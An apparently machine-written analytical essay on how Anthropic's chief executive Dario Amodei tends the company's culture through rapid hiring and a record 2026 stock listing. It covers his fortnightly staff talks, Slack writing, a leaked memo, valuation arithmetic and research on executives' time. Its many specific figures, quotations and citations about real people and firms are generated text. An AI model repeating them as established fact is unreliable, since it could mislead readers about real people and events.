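# How Dario Amodei manages Anthropic's culture through rapid growth and a stock market listing

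## What Amodei said, and the company he was describing

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In an interview published on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* on 13 February 2026, he estimated that he "probably" spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time "making sure the culture of Anthropic is good". Nine months later, Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. By then, its staff had roughly doubled since the interview.

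Amodei gave the estimate at the end of a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, which is mostly about the technical prospects of AI, the finances of AI companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. Patel ended by remarking that technology executives do not usually write fifty-page memos every few months, and asked how Amodei had built a job that allows it. Amodei replied that he had written the latest one over the winter break, then offered culture as the broader explanation. Anthropic had grown to 2,500 people, and although he still tried to follow model training, launches and product development, he could no longer get involved in every detail. He described work on culture as "leveraged", meaning that a little of his effort there affected a great many people.

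Amodei wants Anthropic to be a good place to work, where people think of themselves as one team and trust that their colleagues are there "for the right reason". He wants to avoid staff "fighting each other", which he said was getting worse at some other AI companies as they grew (he declined to name them). His remedy relies heavily on leaders, and him above all, repeatedly explaining what the company is for and what its strategy is. With 2,500 staff, that means writing to everyone or addressing everyone, as he does for an hour every two weeks.

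Amodei's figure is rough. He hedged it, gave it as a range, and did not list the activities he counts. It also depends on how he defines culture. A chief executive who counts explaining strategy to the staff as culture will report a larger share than one who counts the same hour as strategy, and Amodei plainly does the former.

### How the remark travelled

The remark reached a wider public through *Fortune*, where the reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote it up in three versions, all with the same quotation. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (26 February 2026) described a company with 2,500 employees and a value of $380 billion. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time* (7 June) kept the staff figure, raised the value to $965 billion and added that Anthropic had just filed confidentially for an IPO. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible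 $2 trillion IPO* (17 October) put the staff at 3,500 and the possible value of the listing at $2 trillion.

Each version of the *Fortune* article credits the podcast and dates the interview to February, and the June version includes a note that an earlier one had already run. But the October headline joins the IPO to the culture estimate with a "but", and a hurried reader would wrongly conclude that Amodei had been asked how he was spending the weeks before a listing. In February Anthropic had not yet submitted anything to the regulator, and Amodei did not mention going public in his answer about culture.

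Several phrases repeated alongside the quotation are also *Fortune*'s own. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Amodei spends "almost half his time" on culture, which overstates even the upper figure in his offhand February 2026 estimate of "a third, maybe 40%" and leaves out the lower one. His own estimate is the fairer one to hold him to. The articles open with the claim that culture is "the most important thing he does each day", but in that answer Amodei didn't rank his tasks or say anything about each day. The February headline makes the strongest claim, that culture is "the only thing that will win the AI race". Amodei's closest statement in the interview was milder. He called candour with the staff "an enormous strength of the company" and said it makes Anthropic more likely to accomplish its mission.

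### The founders and the mission

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had worked there on the early language model GPT-2. His sister Daniela Amodei, also a co-founder, is Anthropic's president and by his account runs the company day to day. Amodei named himself, Daniela and the other co-founders among the people who hold the culture in place.

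Anthropic's mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its IPO, this is the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The seven co-founders arranged to keep just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing.

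Anthropic sells AI mainly to other businesses, and it has grown at a rate with few precedents. Amodei told Patel that revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 or $10 billion in 2025. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports actual revenue of only $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025, so Amodei's figures must be annualised rates, meaning the latest month or so multiplied up to a full year. Revenue for the same nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Oreskovic also reports a net loss of $104 billion for that period, mostly because of how Anthropic accounted for its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

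### How fast it grew

The company in *Fortune*'s October headline was much larger than the one Amodei described in the quotation. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), a *Fortune* article of 1 December, gives the latest headcount, 5,300 employees, in a passage on the IPO.

| Date of report (2026) | Staff | Value of the company | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
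| 26 February | 2,500 | $380 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 7 June | 2,500 | $965 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 17 October | 3,500 | up to $2 trillion (a forecast for the IPO) | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 1 December | 5,300 | $1.35 trillion | Fore |

The staff column cannot be right. If Anthropic had 3,500 people on 17 October and 5,300 on 1 December, it added 1,800 in 45 days, or forty a day. Steady growth from February to December would have meant just under ten a day, and nearly 4,900 people by the middle of October. Hiring is never perfectly steady, but the October figure was almost certainly out of date when *Fortune* printed it. The June figure also looks out of date, since it repeats the number Amodei had given four months earlier.

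The valuation column moves in jumps because, until November, occasional deals with private investors set the company's valuation. The $965 billion figure comes from a funding round in late May, in which Anthropic raised $65 billion. It was two and a half times the February valuation, set little more than three months earlier.

Amodei's estimate that he spent 40% of his time on culture dates from when Anthropic had 2,500 staff. His reason was that the company had grown too large for him to reach people one by one or follow the work in detail. That reason is stronger now that Anthropic has 5,300 staff. The job is also harder, because more than half of the people whose values and habits he is trying to shape arrived after he gave the interview, even before counting those who replaced people who left.

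### From private company to listed one

Anthropic took its first formal step toward a stock market listing on 1 June, when it sent a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing was confidential, so the regulator could review it before investors and rivals could read it. In a two-paragraph announcement, Anthropic set no price or number of shares and said the filing gave it "the option to go public".

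Over the summer, investors came to expect a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). That figure was still circulating when *Fortune* repeated the culture quotation in October.

On 26 October Anthropic made public its prospectus, the part of the Form S-1 in which a company sets out its business, its risks and who controls it before an IPO. In it, Anthropic made an unusual request that buyers try not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms", and told them it would balance profit against the public good.

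The roadshow, the round of pitches to large investors, opened on 10 November at a bad moment. Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) described a sharp sell-off in AI stocks, with the Nasdaq down 5.5% in the previous week. The midterm elections had raised fears of stricter regulation, and Nvidia, the chipmaker and one of Anthropic's main partners, had opened an investigation after reports about its own chief executive. The day before the roadshow opened, an Anthropic representative emailed terms to banks, then sent a second message saying the pricing figures were wrong, according to the Reuters account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The terms Anthropic filed were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, valuing the company at up to $1.4 trillion.

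Demand was stronger than the range implied. Dina reported that by the Sunday before pricing, investors had ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and enlarged the sale to 980 million shares, of which the company sold 956.4 million and existing holders sold 23.6 million. Dina cites Bloomberg reporting that those holders were the seven co-founders.

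At $83 each, 980 million shares come to $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compares this total with the previous record, the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June. About $2 billion from this basic offering went to the co-founders rather than to Anthropic. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brings the total to about $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, had separately agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

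Trading began on Thursday 19 November. The first trade was at $111.50, more than a third above the offer price, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). On Tuesday 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By the close on Monday 30 November they had recovered to about $105, more than 26% above the offer price.

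Many employees held shares or rights to shares as part of their pay, and the listing had made hundreds of them very rich on paper. While Anthropic was private, the value of those holdings had changed a few times a year. Now the public could watch it fall by a third and recover most of the loss within eight trading days.

### Why the published values disagree

Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, sometimes for the same day. ABC News valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion. Oddly, Fore gives $1.35 trillion alongside a share price of $105, which seems to pair a lower valuation with a higher share price.

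The outlets' valuations almost certainly differ because they multiply the price by different numbers of shares. One method counts only shares outstanding, those that exist now. The other, the "fully diluted" count, adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The promises are mostly options, which let the holder buy a share at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once conditions such as length of service are met. Bot Mutiny took the counts from the filing of 10 November, which gives 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering and another 2.85 billion in options and stock units.

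Few outlets state which method they used, but dividing each published value by the share price shows which one it was. The table also includes a figure for the low point on 24 November, from *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026).

| Moment (2026) | Share price | Published value | Shares implied | Apparent basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price, 18 November (Dina) | $83 | $1.49 trillion | 18.0 billion | fully diluted (stated) |
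| First trade, 19 November (ABC News) | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 18.0 billion | fully diluted |
| Close, 19 November (ABC News) | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion | fully diluted |
| Close, 19 November (Bhuiyan) | $97 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion | outstanding |
| Low, 24 November (Faisal) | $75.61 | $999.5 billion | 13.2 billion | outstanding |
| Close, 30 November (Fore) | about $105 | $1.35 trillion | 12.9 billion | outstanding |

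The figures fall into two groups. The lower group fits the filing well, allowing for rounding and for the shares Anthropic added when it enlarged the sale. The upper group, the fully diluted values, fits less well. Those values imply 18 billion shares, about 2 billion more than the 15.9 billion total of outstanding shares, options and stock units. The larger offering, the underwriters' option and the private placement could account for some 600 million of the difference, but it is unclear what makes up the rest.

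Either share count is legitimate if used consistently. Investors in private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count, so the figure comparable to May's $965 billion is the $1.49 trillion at the offer price. By that count, Anthropic briefly reached the $2 trillion predicted over the summer after trading opened on 19 November, and at $105 a share it was worth about $1.9 trillion. Options and stock units are mainly a way of paying employees, so a valuation based only on outstanding shares leaves out much of what Anthropic has promised its staff.

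## Dividing the chief executive's time

Amodei can spend a third or more of his week on culture largely because his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, manages the executives. His only direct report is his chief of staff, and every other senior leader reports to her (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff*). The average chief executive has about ten direct reports, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has roughly sixty. Amodei told Bloomberg that having one was "incredibly freeing".

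### Who manages the executives

Daniela had experience of the work from OpenAI, where she was an engineering manager and head of people, and helped to smooth relations between her brother and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That history comes from *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile in the technology news site The Information (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), which also reports that Amodei largely stays out of pay and reorganisations at Anthropic and leaves most of the organisation chart to Daniela. He keeps the big strategic questions, such as whether Anthropic should develop its own AI chips and how it should secure the data centres where it trains its models.

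Amodei insists that he works as hard as any other chief executive. As an example, he told Bloomberg about his negotiation with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But by August, according to the profile, he had largely delegated dealings with the Trump administration to other executives.

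Eric Lee, a management professor at Texas A&M University, told Fore that Anthropic "can get away with just one" direct report because its top team probably has fewer roles and levels than Nvidia's. Anthropic had 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 42,000. Anthropic's smaller size explains why it has few executives, but they still need a manager, and Daniela's job has grown as the staff has more than doubled.

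Fore's experts add that a chief executive with few direct reports must trust the leaders below a great deal. At Anthropic that trust is between siblings, and the company's prospectus lists Daniela as chair of the board, which the chief executive answers to. An executive who thought Daniela was managing badly would have to complain to her brother or to the board she leads.

### Where the hours go

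Amodei said he spends between a third and 40% of his time on culture, but did not say how many hours he works. In a 60-hour week, that would be 20 to 24 hours. His fortnightly talk averages half an hour a week, at most 2.5% of that time.

Amodei named few other activities. He told Patel that he prepares a three- or four-page document for each talk, and that he writes and comments in his own channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, often in response to an employee's question or a concern raised in an internal survey.

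If he spent ten hours preparing each talk, preparation and delivery would take five and a half hours a week, leaving 14.5 to 18.5 hours unaccounted for. To fill that time with Slack alone, he would have to write for two to three hours a day, seven days a week. That is possible, since he leads by writing, but he probably also counts meetings, conversations with the other founders and perhaps his public essays toward the total.

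He said he addressed the staff together because the company had grown too large to reach person by person, and that claim is easier to check. Meeting each of 2,500 employees alone for 15 minutes would take 625 hours. If he spent all 24 of his weekly culture hours on these meetings, they would take half a year, or more than a year with 5,300 employees.

Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have expected that second number so soon. In August, Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that executives did not plan to add many people to a staff of just over 3,000, because they did not want to lay anyone off as Claude took on more work.

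Amodei also affects how other people spend their time. Senior executives compare him to a lighthouse, whose attention swings around the company and brings a lot of focus to whatever it lands on. In July he turned his attention to a group of Anthropic's economists, who were estimating what would happen to growth and jobs if AI began to automate invention. So he influences more people than his one direct report, but the teams he isn't paying attention to depend on Daniela and her executives to notice their problems.

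### What studies of executives' time have found

*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) has the most detailed evidence on how chief executives spend their weeks. The two Harvard Business School professors followed 27 chief executives, 25 of them men, for 13 weeks each. The companies averaged $13.1 billion in annual revenue, and most were listed. Each executive's assistant logged the time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, and regularly checked the coding with the executive. The logs cover nearly 60,000 hours in total.

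These executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, so the assumed 60 hours for Amodei is reasonable. According to BloombergQuint's summary of the study, they spent 72% of their working time in meetings and 55% of that meeting time with their own senior executives. Meetings with senior executives therefore took up about 40% of their working week, or 25 hours, which is about as long as Amodei says he spends on culture. He surely still meets some of his executives, but having Daniela manage them could free much of the time he needs.

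Whether Amodei's figure is unusually high depends on what he counts as culture. In Porter and Nohria's breakdown by activity, organisation and culture take up 16% of working time, or ten hours a week, which is half of Amodei's lower figure. Developing people and relationships takes up another 25%, bringing the total to 41%. Amodei would probably count much of that second category, since he talks about teamwork and trust when he explains what he means by culture.

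The executives in the study spent an average of 43% of their time on their own stated priorities, with a range from 14% to 80%. If culture is Amodei's main priority, spending a third or 40% of his time on it is ordinary, though choosing culture as the main priority is unusual.

These comparisons are loose because they set a remembered estimate beside a logged diary. In the Harvard study, assistants logged each quarter-hour soon after it happened, using the same headings for every executive. Someone recalling a typical week has no such headings and may best remember the work he thinks matters most. The Harvard sample is also limited. All 27 executives had attended a workshop for newly appointed chief executives of large companies, whereas Amodei co-founded Anthropic and has led it through growth that few of them can have faced.

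Porter and Nohria also give a reason to worry about Amodei's reliance on writing and on speaking to thousands of people at once. The chief executives they studied did 61% of their work face to face, and they consider such contact central to the job. They warn that a chief executive who spends too little time with colleagues will seem insular and out of touch. Amodei takes questions and replies to comments, which helps, but people are selective about what they raise in front of the whole company.

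Neither professor tested whether one use of time makes a company more successful. Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun tried to in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020). They surveyed 1,114 chief executives in six countries by telephone every day for a week, a much larger sample but a much shorter record. An algorithm sorted the executives into two types by their pattern of activities. "Leaders" spent more time in high-level meetings that brought several parts of the company together, while "managers" had more one-to-one meetings with people in core functions such as production.

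Companies that hired leaders performed better, though the difference took about three years to appear after the appointment. Bandiera and her co-authors estimated that the gap came from mismatches, in which companies that needed one type of chief executive had hired the other, so they did not conclude that every company needs a leader. Amodei's concern with the whole company resembles the leaders', but much of the high-level co-ordination that defined them is presumably Daniela's job at Anthropic, so the study offers little direct support for his approach. The three-year delay does suggest that it would be premature to judge his use of time by a quarter's revenue or two weeks of share prices.

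### The investors' complaints

Some of Anthropic's investors dislike how Amodei does his job. "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO," one major investor told Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati. Others complained that he doesn't seem to listen even to experienced people in the technology industry, including on serious threats to the business such as the Pentagon dispute and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. Few people close to the company could name anyone who influences him much beyond his sister, the five other co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark, who has no formal position there.

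The profile opens at a meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026, when public opinion of AI was very poor. A director suggested a publicity campaign about benefits such as new drugs. Amodei refused, saying that the stakes were "more existential" than those other technology companies had faced. During the World Cup that summer, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

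Most of these critics are anonymous and all of them have money at stake, so each complaint has to be judged separately. Before investing, one investor wrote in his notes that he didn't think Amodei cared about making money. That indifference would be a risk to an investor, but it is close to what Anthropic promises as a public benefit corporation. The charge that he ignores advice is more serious, because a chief executive who is wrong about safety or politics needs someone who can tell him so.

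The religious comparison matters most for culture. Former employees said that Amodei's sense of historic purpose strengthens loyalty, and the profile describes a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that his output had "established a constellation of beliefs". Shared beliefs help thousands of people work towards the same end, but they also make it harder to notice when the person who supplied them is mistaken. When the economists presented their estimates in July, Amodei told them the results matched what he already thought.

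Amodei's defenders dispute this account. A person close to him told The Information that any employee can argue with him on Slack and "he'll respond in good faith as a peer". Brad Carson, a former congressman, called him "extremely principled" and attributed much of the criticism to envy. Carson is not a neutral source, because Anthropic funds the political nonprofit he runs. He also said that Amodei rejected his proposal to keep Anthropic's donations anonymous, as most donors to such groups do, and insisted on disclosing them.

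In another case, Amodei overruled his finance team, which had complained that running Anthropic's filters for conversations about biological weapons was reducing profit margins. He kept the filters for safety reasons, and here the mission required him to reject commercial advice.

The company's results are the strongest reply to the investors. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in annualised revenue earlier in 2026, and by August outside firms estimated that revenue at $70 billion. At that rate it would soon be larger than the software company Oracle, with about 97% fewer employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz nonetheless considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards.

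A chief executive with one direct report can evidently preside over a very successful business. Anthropic's results cannot show how much of that success came from Amodei's work on culture, since demand for AI that writes software would have helped a less harmonious company too. Amodei has also admitted that he bought too little computing power to meet demand, and Anthropic now pays Elon Musk's SpaceX more than $1 billion a month to help make up the shortage.

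### Dependence on one person

Anthropic treats Amodei's public standing as a business risk. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, names his reputation as one of the most striking. The Pentagon dispute is another, and Anthropic warns that it could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

The risk has grown with his fame. By September he had become the face of AI in America, "like it or not" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's man of the moment*), after a smear campaign from Trump's supporters, mockery on *Saturday Night Live* and a private dinner with the president. An attack on him now easily becomes an attack on Anthropic. It would also harm the culture, because so much of what staff believe about the company's purpose comes from what he says and writes.

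Outside shareholders can do little about this by voting, since the founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, thinks investors still have power because Anthropic needs their money for chips and data centres. Mowshowitz's figures support this view. Before the IPO, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Ries asked what would happen when the share price fell. It dropped below the offer price in November, but not for long enough to answer his question.

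If the division of labour began to fail, the first signs would probably appear inside the company. Executives might take disputes to Amodei because Daniela's decisions no longer settled them, or teams might put off ordinary choices until he had commented on Slack. His absence would be a harder test of the arrangement. Other leaders help explain the company, but it is hard to picture anyone else giving the fortnightly talk, which staff call the "Dario Vision Quest".

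## Telling the whole company what is happening

Staff call Amodei's fortnightly talk the "Dario Vision Quest", often shortened to DVQ. He did not choose the name, and told Patel that he had resisted it because it made him sound as if he were "smoking peyote or something". At each talk he covers three or four topics from his prepared document, usually drawn from events inside Anthropic, its models and products, the rest of the AI industry, and world politics as it affects AI. He tells staff what he and the other leaders think, then takes questions. He says a large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video.

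Founded, a business news site, adds that Amodei uses no slides and covers the company's missteps. 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a Chinese digest of The Information's profile, describes him giving frank opinions on AI, politics, war and society in these talks. It also reports that staff talk about him as a kind of mystic, and that one said he can see the future.

### Slack and the notebooks

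Between talks, Amodei continues the discussion in his Slack channel. He often responds there to internal surveys, which can include the views of people who would never speak up in front of thousands of colleagues.

Employees write in much the same way. Each has a personal Slack "notebook", open to colleagues, and uses it rather like an X feed, according to Digital Today's summary of a podcast interview with Anthropic's head of growth. Meyer's *Mission as Management* describes the entries as stream-of-consciousness posts about hopes, fears and observations. Founded notes that Amodei's long posts attract long replies, which build up into a running archive of the company's arguments.

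A new employee can therefore read how colleagues argued over a decision, which few companies of this size allow. But the archive is now too large for anyone to read in full. Drew Bent, an Anthropic employee, remembers one colleague who arranged a meeting with every new hire and another who read every message in every channel. Bent wrote that neither is possible now, "for humans at least", and questioned how long the writing culture would last.

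### The case for speaking directly

Amodei's first argument for the talks, as he told Patel, is that a direct connection with staff is hard to achieve when messages pass down "six levels deep". If each level passed on 90% of a message accurately, only about half of it would survive six levels. Growth strengthens this argument, since more staff usually means more levels, while a talk reaches 5,300 people as directly as it reached 2,500.

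As the company grows, a smaller share of the staff can ask questions at the talks. If each of the year's 26 talks left time for ten questions, all from different people, 260 people would be heard, which is about a tenth of a staff of 2,500 but only a twentieth of 5,300. Bad news also has to pass through the same six levels to reach Amodei, and the talk does little about that. Slack and the surveys work better for this, provided that he sees the right posts.

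He also wants to avoid "corpo speak", his term for defensive corporate language. He accepts that companies often need it in public, where plenty of people interpret their words in bad faith. Inside Anthropic, he wants a reputation for telling the truth and acknowledging problems. This makes sense, because staff learn nothing from good news if their chief executive would announce it however things were going, and a leader who admits failures is more believable when he reports success. But employees who know he speaks less openly in public may stop believing his public statements, including his promises.

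Amodei said he can be "entirely unfiltered" because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. But every hire makes a leak more likely, even if the new staff are as trustworthy as the old. If each employee had a one in 5,000 chance of leaking a particular message, the chance that somebody would leak it would be about 6% in a company of 300, 39% with 2,500 staff and 65% with 5,300. The real odds are unknown and surely vary with the message.

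Amodei seems to doubt that new staff are like earlier staff. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relays an Axios report that he worries recent hires are joining for the money. The headline is a joke at his expense, and the report rests on one unnamed source. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives the worry some support. In it, three former employees and two other people familiar with the company say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

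### Whether staff disagree with him

Anthropic's head of growth encourages employees to "argue with Dario" on Slack. Bent described internal dissent as "alive and healthy" and wrote that it often produces the most praised documents and posts. These first-hand accounts fit Amodei's description of a company that debates how to accomplish its mission.

But both witnesses worked at Anthropic when they gave their accounts, and dissent that wins praise is the easiest kind to see. Objections that colleagues ignored, or that employees deleted before posting, go unnoticed. The *Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people for the profile that Slashdot excerpts, and the former employees among them asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. They may have feared legal trouble or harm to their careers rather than the consequences of arguing on Slack. Still, people who fully trusted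 the company to tolerate dissent would have less reason to hide their names.

The *Post* also reported that staff treat several of Amodei's beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. An employee can argue freely about how to carry out the mission and still find it awkward to question those beliefs, especially if they are in awe of Amodei, as some staff are.

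Research on "employee voice", the study of when people raise problems with those above them, suggests that some Anthropic employees may keep their concerns from Amodei. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship they valued. The sample was small, but Amodei has far more power over an Anthropic employee's prospects than an ordinary manager has.

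In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), a study of more than 3,000 employees at a restaurant chain, James Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees spoke up more when they saw their managers as open to ideas, largely because they then felt safe doing so. But these employees dealt with their managers at work, and openness is easier to judge in a weekly meeting than on a stage. Amodei's replies on Slack probably encourage disagreement more than his talks do, because everyone can see how he treats a person who contradicts him. The most convincing evidence of his openness would be a decision he reversed after an employee argued against it.

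### Radical transparency at Bridgewater

Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Dalio went much further. As he explains in his book *Principles* (2017), Bridgewater recorded nearly all its meetings for staff to review, and employees used an app to rate one another during discussions. The firm expected them to criticise anyone, including Dalio. It then gave more weight in decisions to people with strong records on the subject.

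Dalio argues that hidden disagreement leads to bad decisions, and that people improve faster when they hear exactly what others think of them. Critics say constant exposure makes people more guarded. Bridgewater grew into the world's largest hedge fund under this system, which shows that a company can succeed with it, but investment success doesn't settle the dispute. In *The Fund* (2023), the journalist Rob Copeland portrays a workplace where staff feared humiliation and learned to please Dalio. Dalio has dismissed the book as sensational and inaccurate.

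Amodei's version is gentler and narrower. Staff hear a great deal about what he thinks and can reply, but nobody has described a system of public ratings at Anthropic. That spares employees the worst of what Copeland describes, but it leaves Anthropic relying on people choosing to criticise their chief executive, whereas Bridgewater made criticism part of the job. At both companies the founder decides what counts as a good argument, which is a weakness.

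### The memo that leaked

On 27 February 2026, two weeks after the podcast appeared, Amodei wrote an unusually angry post to his staff. President Trump had just announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. The post stayed inside Anthropic until 4 March, when The Information published its contents.

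Amodei had called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and its staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). He called public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "straight up lies" and accused him of giving Trump "dictator-style praise". Some of Anthropic's supporters were dismayed, because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

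Parts of the memo were more useful to staff than the insults. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater* quotes a passage on the Pentagon policy that requires human involvement in firing weapons. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth could change the policy alone, so it was not "a real constraint". He could have explained this without calling anyone a moron, and it would have helped employees who were wondering why Anthropic had refused terms that OpenAI accepted.

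Amodei apologised for the post's tone the day after the leak, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had neither leaked the post nor asked anyone else to. He said he had written it within hours of the three announcements, on "a difficult day for the company", and that it was now out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also apologised in an interview with *The Economist*, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026).

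The leak did some damage, though its extent is hard to measure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo jeopardized the negotiations with the Pentagon. Albergotti's sources in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (2026) said that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out their threat. But Hegseth had announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, and the formal letter reached Anthropic on the day of the leak. At most, the memo helped end a chance to settle a dispute that was already serious.

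Albergotti argued that Amodei had kept the habits of a small laboratory for too long. In the early days Amodei had been the "wise professor", thinking aloud on Slack and trusting staff to keep it to themselves. By March anything he said could make news, and Albergotti thought the memo was bound to leak. He also thought it was unnecessary because everyone at Anthropic already knew how Amodei felt.

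The apology conflicted with what Amodei had told Patel, that staff hear the truth from him while the public often gets something more defensive. He was now telling the public that he had given staff a version he did not fully stand by, and he didn't say which of its claims he had dropped. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* called the statement "corporate groveling". An employee who agreed would conclude that the memo was the honest version, while one who believed the apology would learn that "unfiltered" can also mean hasty. A talk from a prepared document is less likely to be hasty than a post written in anger within hours of bad news.

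### What the law allows

Going public adds legal risks to the political ones. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, and regulators can treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company may make offers orally, but written offers must, with limited exceptions, use an approved type of prospectus. The confidential draft Anthropic submitted in June did not count as a filing, so these looser rules applied only from its public filing on 26 October.

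These rules let a chief executive talk to employees about their work, but a message to staff becomes publicity if it leaks. In August 2011, while the discount site Groupon was waiting to go public, its chief executive, Andrew Mason, sent employees a long defence of its finances. The press obtained it almost immediately, and commentators asked whether he had broken the rules. The law also treats a live talk as speech, even over video, but a Slack post as writing. In the weeks before the IPO, Amodei could therefore speak frankly in the DVQ more safely than he could write frankly in his Slack channel, as long as nobody shared a recording or his notes.

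Once the shares trade, Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") bars the company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts. The rule does not cover what the company tells its own employees, because they owe it a duty of confidence. But an employee who learns something that would matter to investors may not trade on it or tip off anyone else. If Amodei told 5,300 people about an unreleased model or a weak quarter, they would all be insiders until the news became public.

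Many of those people have shares to sell. Anthropic let staff sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Listed companies usually manage the conflict by letting employees trade only in set periods, typically after quarterly results. Amodei could also leave sensitive facts out of his talks or wait until Anthropic had published them. Either choice would make him somewhat less candid about models and products, but would leave him fairly free to discuss the mission, the company's values or geopolitics.

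Lawsuits can also make internal messages public. Shareholders who sue a company can demand those messages, and a searchable archive of long, frank posts would give their lawyers a lot of material. One of Amodei's memos has already emerged through court records. In 2022 he told staff that he saw a 20 to 30% chance of AI destroying humanity or permanently stunting it, according to the *Post*. Anthropic's prospectus also warns of existential risk, but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The more Amodei's internal posts differ from what he tells investors, the more useful they would be to someone suing him.

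### Since the listing

The talks do not appear to have changed so far. Four days after trading began, Slashdot quoted the *Post* describing them as twice-monthly, the frequency Amodei gave in February. He also kept talking about contentious subjects after the March leak, if the August accounts of his opinions on politics and war are accurate.

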